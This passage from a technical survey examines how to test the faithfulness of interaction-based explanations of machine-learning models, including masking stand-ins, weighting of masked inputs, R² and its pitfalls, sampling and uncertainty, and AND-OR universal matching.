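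Sridhar and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and how often it does so on clean ones. It is zero if the frequencies match. If the model classifies 50% of clean scans and 80% of masked scans as healthy, the divergence is 0.19. Such a shift doesn't prove bias by itself, because covering a tumour should make a "healthy" prediction more likely. In the brain scans, however, the shift persisted when the masking avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

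*Robust Infidelity* (2023) finds a similar problem in text, where removing words produces inputs whose embeddings lie away from those of ordinary text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) therefore argues that masking may test a model's robustness to unusual inputs rather than how much information the masked words carried. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests this concern in a controlled setting where the correct attributions are known. When the replacement pixels had values absent from the network's training data, perturbation-based tests agreed much less with the ground truth about which attribution methods were best.

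The choice of stand-in can also determine how much variation in the model's output there is to explain. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains a model that classifies molecules, and compares three stand-ins for a masked atom's features: their average over the molecule, all zeros and all ones. The standard deviation of the model's output over masked inputs was about 6.5 with ones, compared with about 0.2 with the average. Most of the variation that a surrogate had to predict with ones was presumably due to the ones themselves. The method recovered Shapley values well with all three stand-ins, but its pairwise interactions were less accurate with ones (a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the exact values, against about 0.87).

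A surrogate that predicts f well on strange inputs still correctly describes the model on those inputs. The objection that the inputs are strange matters if someone uses the interactions to explain how the model processes ordinary sentences, which is usually the point of computing them.

### Making masked inputs less strange

One remedy is to train the model on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this during fine-tuning, then applies a statistical test for inputs that differ from the training distribution. Masked datasets passed consistently only after this kind of fine-tuning, though a few still failed when every word was masked. Passing is fairly weak evidence, because the test can show that inputs are out of distribution but can't confirm that they are in distribution. The resulting explanation also applies to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't help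 someone who wants to explain a model already in use.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They train a linear transformation of the logits so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the clean input. With this correction, LIME and SHAP better identified the features of brain scans that are enough on their own to preserve the model's confidence.

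For a faithfulness test, this correction has two drawbacks. First, it pulls masked outputs toward the original prediction even when masking has removed the evidence for it, so it may weaken real effects along with artefacts. Second, if it multiplies all of a two-class model's log-odds by one constant and adds another, it scales every interaction by the same factor and leaves R² unchanged once the surrogate is refitted. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, since the bias depends strongly on the share of features masked. Separate corrections can change R², but they can also create interactions because they depend on how many words are present.

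A third option is to look for a better stand-in. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls a baseline neutral if the model's output on it is uninformative, which for two classes means log-odds of 0. This condition is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. In the three-word example, the input that keeps "fails" and "impress" also has log-odds of 0, because their effects cancel.

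Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, learn the baseline instead, because a wrong baseline splits one interaction into several. For example, the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) at x = 3 and y = 4 has a single AND effect of w for the pair when the baselines are 2 and 3, since removing either variable makes the product zero. With baselines of 1 and 1, it has a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and a pair effect of 6w. A set of m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m. Ren and colleagues therefore look for the baselines that give the simplest explanation, in practice by penalizing low-order effects.

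On artificial functions with known answers, the method found the right baseline for at least 98% of variables in one collection and 87% to 92% in another. For image classifiers, where nobody knows the right answer, the method was scored by the strength of the interactions that survived masking or that masking created, with lower scores being better. This strength was measured relative to the original image, after subtracting the level found in white noise.

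| Stand-in | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

None of the fixed stand-ins was reliably good, and the mean was the best of the three on digits but the worst on photographs. The learned baseline's advantage is less surprising, since the method minimizes something close to what is being measured. Choosing a stand-in because it makes explanations short also risks circularity, because their shortness is then no longer good evidence that the model itself relies on few interactions.

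An easy precaution is to compute the interactions with two plausible replacements for the masked features. An interaction that keeps its sign and approximate size under both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

### How many words the masked inputs keep

Kang et al. and Butler et al. define R² over all 2^n masked inputs with equal weight. Drawing from these at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each word to decide whether to keep it. With 100 words, the number kept has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so only about one masked input in a thousand keeps more than 65. About 1.5 in 10^17 keep 90 or more. A high R² is therefore little evidence that an explanation is accurate on nearly complete inputs, even though those are the closest to the sentence being explained.

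A surrogate can have a high R² across masked inputs and still be badly wrong on the original input. Suppose that in a ten-word review, "impress" adds 2 to the log-odds and the presence of all ten words together adds another 3. A surrogate that includes only "impress" has an R² of 0.99, because the effect of all ten words together appears in just one of the 1,024 masked inputs. But it predicts 2 for the full review, while the model outputs 5. The error on the full input requires no extra computation and should appear beside R².

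Other weightings favour other inputs. LIME fits its surrogate with a local kernel, whose weights decline exponentially with distance from the full input, at a rate that the user sets. SHAP uses the Shapley kernel, which gives a masked input that keeps s of n features a weight proportional to

1 / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of masked inputs of that size. All inputs of size s together thus get a weight proportional to 1 / (s(n − s)), which is largest when s is 1 or n − 1. The empty and full inputs get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match them exactly.

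*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) lets the user choose the probability p of keeping each feature. Its measure, p-faithfulness, is the squared error weighted by how likely each masked input is at that p. With p = 0.5, all masked inputs count equally, and a higher p gives more weight to those that keep more features.

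For 100 words, the weight is distributed as follows (leaving out the empty and full inputs for the Shapley kernel).

| Weighting | 10 or fewer kept | 35 to 65 kept | 90 or more kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (p = 0.5) | about 0% | 99.8% | about 0% |
| Shapley kernel | 29% | 12% | 29% |
| p = 0.9 | about 0% | about 0% | 58% |

The Shapley kernel covers nearly complete inputs, but it gives just as much weight to nearly empty ones, which are the most open to the off-distribution objection. Baniecki and colleagues recommend a higher p because heavy masking makes images unrecognizable and captions ambiguous.

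A high p makes interactions harder to detect. To tell an interaction between two words from their separate effects, an experimenter needs some inputs in which both are missing. These make up 25% of masked inputs at p = 0.5 but only 1% at p = 0.9. Testing at a second value of p also requires new masks, and therefore new model runs. Reweighting masks drawn at p = 0.5 would not work, because a sample of 10,000 would contain practically no inputs typical of p = 0.9.

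### The most faithful explanation depends on the weighting

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define a family of explanations by their fit. Choose a weight μ(S) for every masked input and a maximum order ℓ, then find the effects e(T) that minimize

Σ μ(S) × (f(S) − Σ e(T))²,

where the outer sum covers all S and the inner one all T ⊆ S with at most ℓ features.

Under uniform weighting, the Fourier form gives the solution directly. Any two different Fourier terms have the same sign on half the masked inputs and opposite signs on the other half, so their product averages to zero. The mean squared error of a surrogate with coefficients G(T) is therefore the sum of (F(T) − G(T))² over all sets. A surrogate of order ℓ has no terms for larger sets, so the best it can do is copy F(T) for every set of up to ℓ features. Its remaining error is the sum of F(T)² over the larger sets. Converting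 the copied coefficients to AND effects gives the Faith-Banzhaf interactions:

e(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), over all T that contain S and have at most ℓ features.

In the three-word example, the Fourier coefficients up to order 1 are 0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and −1 for "impress". The best surrogate without interactions therefore has a constant of −1 and adds 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress".

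Under the Shapley weighting, the surrogate must give 0 for the empty input and 3 for the full one, so its constant is 0 and its three word scores sum to 3. With three words, the other six inputs have equal weights. The model's outputs on the inputs that keep "never" sum to 1. The corresponding sums are −1 for "fails" and 3 for "impress". Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero shows that two words' scores differ by half the difference between their sums, so "never" scores 1 more than "fails", and "impress" scores 1 more than "never". Since the scores sum to 3, they are 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress", which are the Shapley values. Allowing interaction terms up to order ℓ in the same constrained fit gives the Faith-Shap interactions.

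| | Best under uniform weighting | Best under Shapley weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1 | 0 |
| "Never", "fails", "impress" | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Error on the empty and full inputs | 1 on each | 0 |
| Error on the other six | 1 on each | 2 on four, 0 on two |
| R² over all eight, equally weighted | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The two surrogates give the words identical scores and differ only in the constant, but one has an R² of 0.56 and the other 0.11. Someone who cares most about the full sentence should still prefer the one with the lower R², because it gets that sentence exactly right.

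At higher orders, the interactions themselves can differ. Suppose ten words add 1 to the model's output when all are present (an AND effect) and have no other effect. If the surrogate may use only single words and pairs, Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.055 and Faith-Banzhaf gives it 0.004. Each is the most faithful second-order explanation under its own weighting, but a reader would probably notice the pairs in the Faith-Shap explanation and ignore them in the Faith-Banzhaf one.

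Tsai and colleagues also characterize both methods by axioms. Both satisfy linearity, treat interchangeable features equally, and assign zero to any interaction that includes a feature with no influence. Faith-Shap is the only member of the family that also satisfies efficiency, meaning that all the effects add up to f(full) − f(none). Faith-Banzhaf instead satisfies a rule about merging two features into one. These uniqueness results don't settle which weighting a user should want. Tsai and colleagues prove that efficiency holds exactly when the empty and full inputs have infinite weight, so requiring it means deciding that those two inputs matter most.

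The choice of test masks affects how to read published comparisons. Kang and colleagues test every method on uniformly drawn masks. On film reviews of 64 to 127 words, SHAP has an average R² of −1.17, while single-word scores fitted under uniform weighting reach 0.66. Sampling error in SHAP's estimates may account for part of the gap, but the weighting alone can produce a very low score. In the ten-word example, the exact Shapley values are 0.1 per word, and their R² on uniform masks is about −280. SHAP's low scores are good evidence against using it to predict the model's output on half-masked reviews, a task it was not fitted for.

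### Testing on masks the surrogate has not seen

A surrogate with as many terms as training outputs can normally fit those outputs exactly, even if they are random, which is the counterpart here of the universal matching property. With 100 words, a constant plus all single words and pairs makes 5,051 terms. Smaller surrogates can still partly fit random outputs. Fitting 200 coefficients to 1,000 random numbers gives an expected R² of about 0.2 on those numbers, and more if the experimenter first picks the 200 most promising terms from a larger pool.

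The three-word example shows the same thing without any randomness. Fitting a constant and three word scores to the four inputs that keep at most one word gives a constant of 0 and scores of −1, −2 and 2, with an R² of 1. On the other four inputs, the R² of this surrogate is −5.7. It predicts −3 instead of 1 for "never fails" and −1 instead of 3 for the full sentence.

The experimenter should draw the test masks separately at random and not use them to fit coefficients or choose settings. Butler and colleagues choose settings such as tree depth by five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the training masks once to check a model fitted to the rest. The best cross-validation score tends to be slightly too high because it is the best of many attempts. Butler and colleagues report faithfulness on 1,000 test masks per input, and Kang and colleagues use 10,000.

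Random test masks are almost certain to be new on long inputs, but they can't all be new on very short ones. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, collects 16,128 training outputs for a review of 8 to 11 words, but an 11-word review has only 2,048 masked inputs. Most or all of the 10,000 test masks must have been in the training data, so a high score on these reviews shows that the surrogate can summarize the outputs it was trained on, not that it can predict new ones. The same is true when Zhang and colleagues match AND-OR models to all 2^n masked inputs. The only other evidence for the surrogate is then how few terms it needs.

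### How many test masks, and how to state the uncertainty

If the masks are independent draws and both the outputs and the errors are roughly normal, the standard error of R² with m test masks is about

2 × √R² × (1 − R²) / √m.

A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side:

| Test masks | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.7 | R² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.10 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 | ±0.01 |
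| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.004 |

For one input, 1,000 masks are enough to distinguish an R² of 0.7 from 0.8, but not from 0.71. When the outputs are far from normally distributed, for instance because they depend almost entirely on one word, the bootstrap is a safer way to compute the confidence interval. The experimenter draws m masks with replacement from the existing m test masks, recomputes R² from the stored outputs and predictions, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the interval. This requires no further model runs.

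The bootstrap can't account for inputs that the sample missed. In the ten-word review above, there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 random masks keeps all ten words, and the interval would then not reflect the missing effect.

The bootstrap needs adjusting if the masks are not independent. Baniecki and colleagues save computation by pairing every masked image with every masked caption, so 100 of each give 10,000 outputs. The estimated error could be as uncertain as one from 50 independent masks in the worst case under their variance bound. The bootstrap should then resample masked images and masked captions instead of individual pairs.

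The precision of an average over many inputs usually depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of masks per input. Butler and colleagues use 20 film reviews, and Kang and colleagues use 20 for each range of lengths. Suppose R² is around 0.7 and varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average over 20 reviews is then about 0.02, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 masks per review lowers it by less than 0.001. Using the same number of model runs to test 200 reviews with 1,000 masks each would lower it to 0.007.

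Some reviews are hard for every surrogate, so a comparison of two methods on the same reviews and test masks can be more precise than either method's average. The experimenter can compute the difference in R² for each review, then a confidence interval for the mean difference.

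## Computing the score: R², its variants and its traps

Once the experimenter has chosen an output and drawn the test masks, each masked input has two numbers: the model's output f(S) and the surrogate's prediction f̂(S). R² turns these pairs into one score:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(S) − f̂(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²,

where both sums run over the test masks and f̄ is the average of f over them. (If the masks have unequal weights, the weights go inside both sums and the average.) The numerator is the surrogate's total squared error. The denominator is the total squared error of a surrogate that ignores which words remain and always predicts the average.

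In the three-word example, the eight outputs average 0.5. The squared deviation from 0.5 is 0.25 for each of the four outputs of 0 or 1, 2.25 each for −1 and 2, and 6.25 each for −2 and 3. These add up to 18, which is the denominator for any surrogate tested on all eight masked inputs.

### Where the definition comes from

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues use this formula, call it faithfulness and cite *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* for it. That paper, by Yifan Zhang, He, Tan and Yuan, defines a related quantity, the interpretation error:

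(average of |f(S) − f̂(S)|^p)^(1/p).

The interpretation error is averaged over whatever distribution of masked inputs the experimenter chooses. With p = 2, it is the root mean squared error, and R² is 1 minus the ratio of its square to the variance of f over the same masks. The citation supports comparing an explanation with the model over many masked inputs, but the cited definition does not include the division by the variance. An interpretation error of 0.05 and an R² of 0.95 are not on the same scale, because the error is in the units of the model's output and lower is better.

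Dividing by the variance is useful because the raw error depends partly on how much the model's output varies. The paper's experiments on photographs masked image regions either with the average pixel value or by blurring. Switching from the average to blurring reduced SHAP's error over all masks from 0.236 to 0.048, and that of the paper's own third-order Fourier method from 0.116 to 0.022. Presumably blurring changed the model's output less, which left less variation to explain. The raw errors don't show whether either method explained a larger share of the remaining variation.

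### What the values mean

R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting the average. It is negative for a surrogate that does worse, with no lower limit, because predictions can be arbitrarily far off.

An R² just below 1 can make an explanation seem more accurate than it is. The root mean squared error is the standard deviation of the outputs times √(1 − R²), so the typical error is 32% of the standard deviation at an R² of 0.9 and still 10% at 0.99.

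R² also measures agreement with the model, not with the truth, so a surrogate for an inaccurate model could have just as high an R² as a surrogate for an accurate one. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained language models to grade students' essays, then fitted surrogates that predicted the models' grades from 61 measurable features of the text, such as average sentence length. On essays not used for fitting, their best type of surrogate had an R² between 0.81 and 0.95. They used a separate statistic to measure how well the models agreed with human graders.

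### One set of interactions, several scores

Suppose an experimenter keeps the three single-word interactions of the running example and drops the pair "never fails". There are at least three ways to build a surrogate from the interactions that remain.

| Coefficients | Constant | "Never", "fails", "impress" | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects, unchanged | 0 | −1, −2, 2 | 32 | −0.78 |
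| AND effects, with an added intercept | 1 | −1, −2, 2 | 24 | −0.33 |
| Refitted by least squares | −1 | 1, 0, 2 | 8 | 0.56 |

With the AND effects unchanged, the surrogate is exact on six inputs and too low by 4 on the two that contain both "never" and "fails". Its average error is 1, so adding an intercept of 1 removes the overall bias but leaves the surrogate too high by 1 on the six inputs and too low by 3 on the other two. Zhang and colleagues use this method to test a model's 100 strongest AND and OR interactions, keeping the coefficients fixed and adding the average error as a constant. Refitting all four numbers instead leaves the surrogate off by 1 on every input.

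The "R² of the single-word interactions" could be any of these three numbers, or −4.33, the score of the single-word OR effects (3, 2 and 2) when they are left unchanged. A paper that gives an R² for its top interactions without saying how it set their coefficients omits a choice that can change the score by more than 1.

Refitting gives the best score a set of terms can get, but it changes what the coefficients mean. The AND effect of "never" is −1, which is the word's effect when it appears alone. After refitting, the word's coefficient is 1, which is its average effect over all contexts. If a paper plots the AND effects but reports the refitted R² of 0.56, the plot and the score belong to different surrogates.

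This problem largely disappears in the Fourier form, because the best surrogate under uniform weighting copies the exact coefficients of the terms it keeps. But researchers estimate the coefficients from a limited number of model runs, so refitting can still help. Butler and colleagues keep the largest Fourier terms and refit them only if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The form of the terms can also matter when all coefficients are fitted from the start. Kang and colleagues observe that regression on Fourier terms, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, typically gives a higher R² than the regressions on AND terms used for Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. Without a penalty, all the terms up to a given order can express the same functions in either form, so under uniform weighting the R² would be the same. With a penalty, the R² can differ because a function with small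 coefficients in one form can have large ones in the other.

Butler and colleagues also plot relative faithfulness, which compares a shortened surrogate with the full set of decision trees it came from. This helps decide how many terms to keep. However, a relative score of 1 only means that dropping terms lost no accuracy, and the full set of trees may itself have been inaccurate.

### Wrong coefficients and missing terms

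A low R² can come from badly chosen coefficients or from missing interactions. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* separates the two with what it calls the truthful gap, which is the surrogate's mean squared error minus the lowest mean squared error possible with the same terms.

With only single words, the smallest possible mean squared error in the example is 1, which the refitted surrogate achieves. The unchanged AND effects have an error of 4, a gap of 3 above the minimum. Adjusting the intercept reduces the gap to 2, and refitting all the coefficients closes it. The remaining error of 1 is due to the missing pair. Someone who sees only that R² is −0.78 might conclude that the model is too complicated for a short explanation, even though three quarters of the error comes from using the wrong coefficients.

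In Fourier terms, the gap is the sum of the squared differences between the surrogate's coefficients and the model's, over the terms the surrogate may use. The paper's published values need some caution because the formula in its appendix squares the sum of the differences instead of summing their squares. With the paper's coding of retained and removed features, that formula gives 9 instead of 3 for the unchanged AND effects. This may be why the paper lists a gap of 15.5 for Faith-Shap on film reviews, even though the gap by definition can't exceed the mean squared error, which is only about 0.006 there.

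### Why summing to the output is not enough

The Shapley values of the running example (1, 0 and 2) satisfy efficiency because they sum to the full output of 3. Efficiency does not guarantee that they account for the model's behaviour, and as a surrogate they have an R² of only 0.11. Changing the constant from 0 to −1 would raise R² to 0.56, but the surrogate would then predict 2 instead of 3 for the full sentence.

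Efficiency is a weak requirement because it constrains only the full input and the empty one. Many other lists of scores meet it. For example, scores of 0, 3 and 0, which give "fails" all the credit for a positive review, also sum to 3, but their R² is −1.44. With 100 words, efficiency still constrains only two of the 2^100 inputs. Kang and colleagues are therefore not surprised that SHAP's R² gets worse as reviews get longer.

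*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* gives a film-review example in which SHAP assigns the word "very" a weight of 15%, but removing the word lowers the model's output by only 6.6%. The paper also works through a polynomial of three features with pairwise interactions. SHAP's surrogate matches the polynomial on only one of eight inputs, the unmasked one, and LIME's surrogate matches it on none. The printed predictions imply an R² of 0.83 for LIME and 0.77 for SHAP. LIME scores higher because its errors are smaller on average, even though it has some error on every input.

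*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) describes a related confusion in explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Shapley values sum to the prediction for every data point, but a feature's value depends on the other features, so the values don't define a single additive function. The same happens with masked inputs. For the input that keeps only "never" and "impress", the recomputed Shapley values are −1 and 2, which correctly sum to 1, but "never" had a value of 1 in the full sentence. Recomputing the values for all eight inputs would reproduce every output, but it would produce eight different explanations.

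Tan and colleagues found that additive explanations trained directly on a model's outputs were generally the most accurate. They call this unsurprising because the training optimizes accuracy. Explanations that included interactions tended to be even more accurate.

### Averaging over many inputs

To summarize R² over many inputs, Kang et al. and Butler et al. compute it separately for each input and take the mean. Zhang et al. instead pool the inputs, dividing the sum of all squared errors by the sum of all squared deviations, with each deviation measured from that input's own average output. The pooled R² is a weighted average of the separate R² values, with the most weight on the inputs whose outputs vary most.

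These two calculations can disagree completely. Take two reviews with these totals:

| | Squared deviation | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Review B | 10 | 30 | −2 |
| Mean of the two | | | −0.53 |
| Pooled | 1,010 | 80 | 0.92 |

Pooling almost hides the failure on review B. The mean makes the method look worse than useless, even though it worked very well on the review where masking changed the output a lot. Pooling is suited to measuring how much of the total variation a method explains, while separate scores are better for judging whether a user can trust the explanation of a particular input.

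The reference point also affects R² when outputs from several reviews are pooled. Suppose one review has outputs around 5, another has outputs around −5, and the standard deviation within each is 1. A surrogate that predicts only each review's average explains nothing about any word. Its R² is 0 if deviations are measured from each review's own average, but 0.96 if they are measured from the average of both reviews together. Zhang and colleagues avoid this error, but a programmer who puts all the outputs into one list and calls a standard R² function will make it.

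A single very negative R² can make the mean unrepresentative. Kang and colleagues tested the Shapley-Taylor index, another way of scoring interactions, on 20 film reviews of 16 to 31 words. The average R² was 0.46 for the second-order version and −710.85 for the third-order version. If 19 of the 20 reviews had an R² of 0.9, one review at about −14,200 would be enough to produce the third-order average, and the median would still be 0.9. It is also possible that the method failed on all 20 reviews, and we can't tell which happened from the mean alone.

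The median, the quartiles and the number of inputs with negative scores would show how the scores are distributed. Replacing negative scores with 0 before averaging is a poor alternative, because it hides how badly a method can fail. When there are only a few groups of inputs, it is best to report every score, as Hemenway and Wolfe do for their six combinations of essay prompt and grading criterion.

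### Other ways to measure the error

R² squares each error, so an error of 4 counts as much as 16 errors of 1. Other measures weigh errors differently or ignore some kinds. The next table applies several of them to the surrogates above. For the last column, both the model and the surrogate classify a review as positive if the log-odds are above 0.

| Surrogate | R² | Largest error | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Same class |
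|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effects, unchanged | −0.78 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 6 of 8 |
| AND effects, added intercept | −0.33 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 4 of 8 |
| Refitted | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 6 of 8 |
| Shapley values | 0.11 | 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 6 of 8 |

The largest error is the strictest measure. Zhang and colleagues limit this error when they extract interactions. The full list must match the model's output on every masked input to within 2% of the average absolute difference between the outputs on full and empty inputs. This limit is no longer guaranteed after they cut the list to 100 interactions. Guaranteeing it also requires running the model on all 2^n masked inputs, since the largest error in a random sample is a poor guide to the worst case.

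Mean absolute error is easier to interpret than R² because it is in the units of the output. Three of the four surrogates have the same mean absolute error, although their R² values run from −0.78 to 0.56. Adding the intercept improves R² but worsens the mean absolute error, because the constant that minimizes squared error is the average error, 1, while the constants that minimize absolute error include the median error, 0.

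Computing the mean absolute error separately for low and high outputs is more informative. The unchanged AND effects are exact on the four inputs with log-odds of 0 or below, and off by 2 on average on the four with positive log-odds. The refitted surrogate is off by 1 in both groups. Surrogates fitted by least squares usually underestimate high outputs and overestimate low ones. On average, the underestimate grows by 1 − R² for each unit by which the output exceeds its mean. At an R² of 0.8, an output two standard deviations above the mean is therefore underestimated by about 0.4 standard deviations. The full input is particularly affected because its output is often among the most extreme. Computing R² within each group would not show this clearly, because outputs within a group are similar by construction, so R² would be low even for a good surrogate.

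One can also count how often the error reaches a set tolerance. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* gives the share of masked inputs on which the surrogate's error is at least 0.1. On film reviews with whole sentences as features, the second-order versions of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap have almost the same root mean squared error (0.0743 and 0.0744). But Shapley-Taylor has errors of at least 0.1 on 12.9% of masked inputs, compared with 8.6% for Faith-Shap, even though Faith-Shap's mean absolute error is slightly higher (0.0590 against 0.0577). R² could not distinguish the two methods, though a user who can tolerate small errors might well prefer Faith-Shap.

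The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of the masked inputs matches the model's. *TRAK* and *ContextCite* call it the linear datamodeling score and compute it as Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets, averaged over examples. Converting the model's log-odds to probabilities doesn't change their order, so the choice between those two outputs matters less. But the rank correlation ignores the constant and the scale. The Shapley values and the refitted surrogate differ only in their constant, so both score 0.74, and multiplying all their predictions by ten would not change that. A high rank correlation therefore supports claims about which maskings lower the output most, but not about how much they lower it.

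The squared ordinary correlation also ignores constant and scale, and some authors call it R². It equals the R² defined here when the explanation is a least-squares fit with a constant and is tested on the data used for fitting, but not in general. The squared correlation is 0.56 for the Shapley values, where R² is 0.11, and 0.11 for the unchanged AND effects, where R² is −0.78. It is never negative, so a paper that reports no negative scores for SHAP on long inputs may have used it instead of R².

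Agreement on the predicted class suits users who care only about decisions, but it needs a baseline. If the model classifies 95% of masked inputs as positive, a surrogate that always predicts "positive" agrees with it 95% of the time. In the example, half the inputs are positive, so the surrogate with the added intercept is no better than a constant guess. Class agreement is also sensitive to tiny errors near the boundary, where predicting 0.01 instead of −0.01 counts as a disagreement.

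### When R² misleads

R² becomes unreliable when masking barely changes the output. Suppose a confident model's log-odds stay close to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the surrogate's typical error is also 0.05. R² is 0, although an error of this size changes the predicted probability by only about 0.0003. If the outputs are nearly identical, R² can be extremely negative, even in an otherwise successful experiment. If they are all identical, the formula divides by zero, and the result may be 0, 1 or an error, depending on the software. The experimenter should set a minimum standard deviation for the outputs in advance, report how many inputs fall below it, and give the root mean squared error for those inputs.

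The opposite problem occurs when one obvious feature causes most of the variation. In the running example, the refitted single-word surrogate has an R² of 0.56. If the effect of "impress" were 10 instead of 2, R² would be 0.96, and if it were 0, R² would be 0.20. In all three cases, the surrogate makes identical errors and omits the interaction between "never" and "fails". A high R² is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has found the important interactions.

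Comparing the surrogate with the best single-word surrogate on the same masks shows how much the interactions add. If adding interactions raises R² from 0.96 to 0.99, the gain is only 0.03, but it removes three quarters of the single-word surrogate's squared error. Even that reduction may have no practical value if the single-word surrogate's errors were already too small to matter.

Random variation in the model's output also limits R². Some commercial models return slightly different probabilities each time they run on the same text. If repeated outputs for the same input have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outputs over all test masks have a standard deviation of 0.2, a quarter of the variance is noise. Even a perfect surrogate would then have an expected R² of about 0.75. Running the model twice on a few dozen masked inputs gives an estimate of this ceiling with few extra queries.

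### What to report

Hemenway and Wolfe establish how well a surrogate fits before they interpret the importance of any feature, because the coefficients of a poorly fitting surrogate describe the surrogate better than the model. For an interaction explanation, readers need the following to judge the fit:

- the output that f measures, the stand-in for masked features, and the number and distribution of the test masks
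- the number of interactions, their form (AND, OR or Fourier), the constant, and whether the coefficients were left unchanged or refitted, with the same coefficients in any plot
- R² together with the standard deviation of f and the root mean squared error, so that readers can tell a bad surrogate from an output that hardly varies
- the R² of the best single-word surrogate on the same test masks
- for several inputs, whether R² is a mean or pooled, the median and quartiles of the separate scores, and the number below zero
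- any inputs left out because their outputs barely varied, and the rule for leaving them out
- the error on the full input, and agreement on the predicted class if people will use the explanation to anticipate decisions

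## Scores on short inputs: AND-OR models tested on every masked input

Ten features give only 1,024 masked inputs, so an experimenter can run the model on all of them and avoid sampling error. Quanshi Zhang's group does this, then computes AND and OR effects from the complete table of outputs, keeps the strongest ones and checks how well they reproduce the table. The R² in its latest study is 0.997. How impressive that is depends on how the group chose the terms, what score random outputs would get, and which ten features it masked.

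### The universal matching theorem

The group bases its method on the universal matching property, which it proves as a theorem. For AND effects, the claim is that the values from the inclusion-exclusion formula reproduce the output on every masked input S:

Σ a(T) = f(S), over all T ⊆ S.

The proof takes a few lines. Replace each a(T) by its formula:

Σ a(T) = Σ Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) f(L), over all T ⊆ S and all L ⊆ T.

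Now collect everything that multiplies one particular output f(L). The sets T that matter contain L and lie inside S, so each consists of L plus m of the k = |S| − |L| remaining features of S. There are C(k, m) such sets for each m, and each contributes (−1)^m. The multiplier of f(L) is therefore

Σ C(k, m) (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k, for m from 0 to k,

which is 0 unless k = 0, when it is 1. Only L = S has k = 0, so f(S) is all that remains.

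In the three-word example, for the input that keeps "never" and "fails", the output f(N) enters the sum once with a plus sign, through a(N), and once with a minus sign, through a(NF), so it cancels. The outputs f(F) and f(none) also cancel.

The proof for OR effects is the same, with masked and kept features swapped. If the experimenter splits f into an AND part and an OR part, the match is exact for any split, even if the AND part is random numbers and the OR part is f minus those numbers.

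The proof doesn't use any property of the model being explained, so an AND-OR model can match even random numbers exactly. Li and Zhang (2023) raise this problem themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warning that the effects may be "just a mathematical transformation" rather than anything the network has learned.

The literature also uses the name "universal matching" for a different claim, that a few strong terms are enough. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem as an equality with all terms, then turns it into an approximate equality with only the strong ones. The approximation is an empirical claim, and showing that most effects are small doesn't establish it, because small effects can add up. With ten features, the full input triggers all 1,023 AND effects. Dropping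 923 effects of size 0.01 gives an error on the full input of about 0.3 if their signs are random, but 9.2 if they all have the same sign. Testing the claim requires dropping the weak terms and measuring the error.

### Extracting a short list

To find a good split, the group starts by dividing each output equally between the two parts, then lets an optimizer adjust the division:

f_and(L) = ½ (f(L) − δ(L)) + γ(L)

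f_or(L) = ½ (f(L) − δ(L)) − γ(L)

Here γ(L) moves part of the output between the AND side and the OR side, and δ(L) is a small remainder that the list may leave unexplained. The optimizer chooses both for every masked input to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR effects. In their May 2026 paper on fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues limit δ to 1% of the difference between the outputs on the full and empty inputs, while Chen and colleagues allow 2%.

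The remainder exists because high-order effects amplify noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if each output has independent noise with variance σ², an effect of order k has noise with variance 2^k × σ². If the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in a tenth-order effect has a standard deviation of 0.32, which could easily look like a real interaction.

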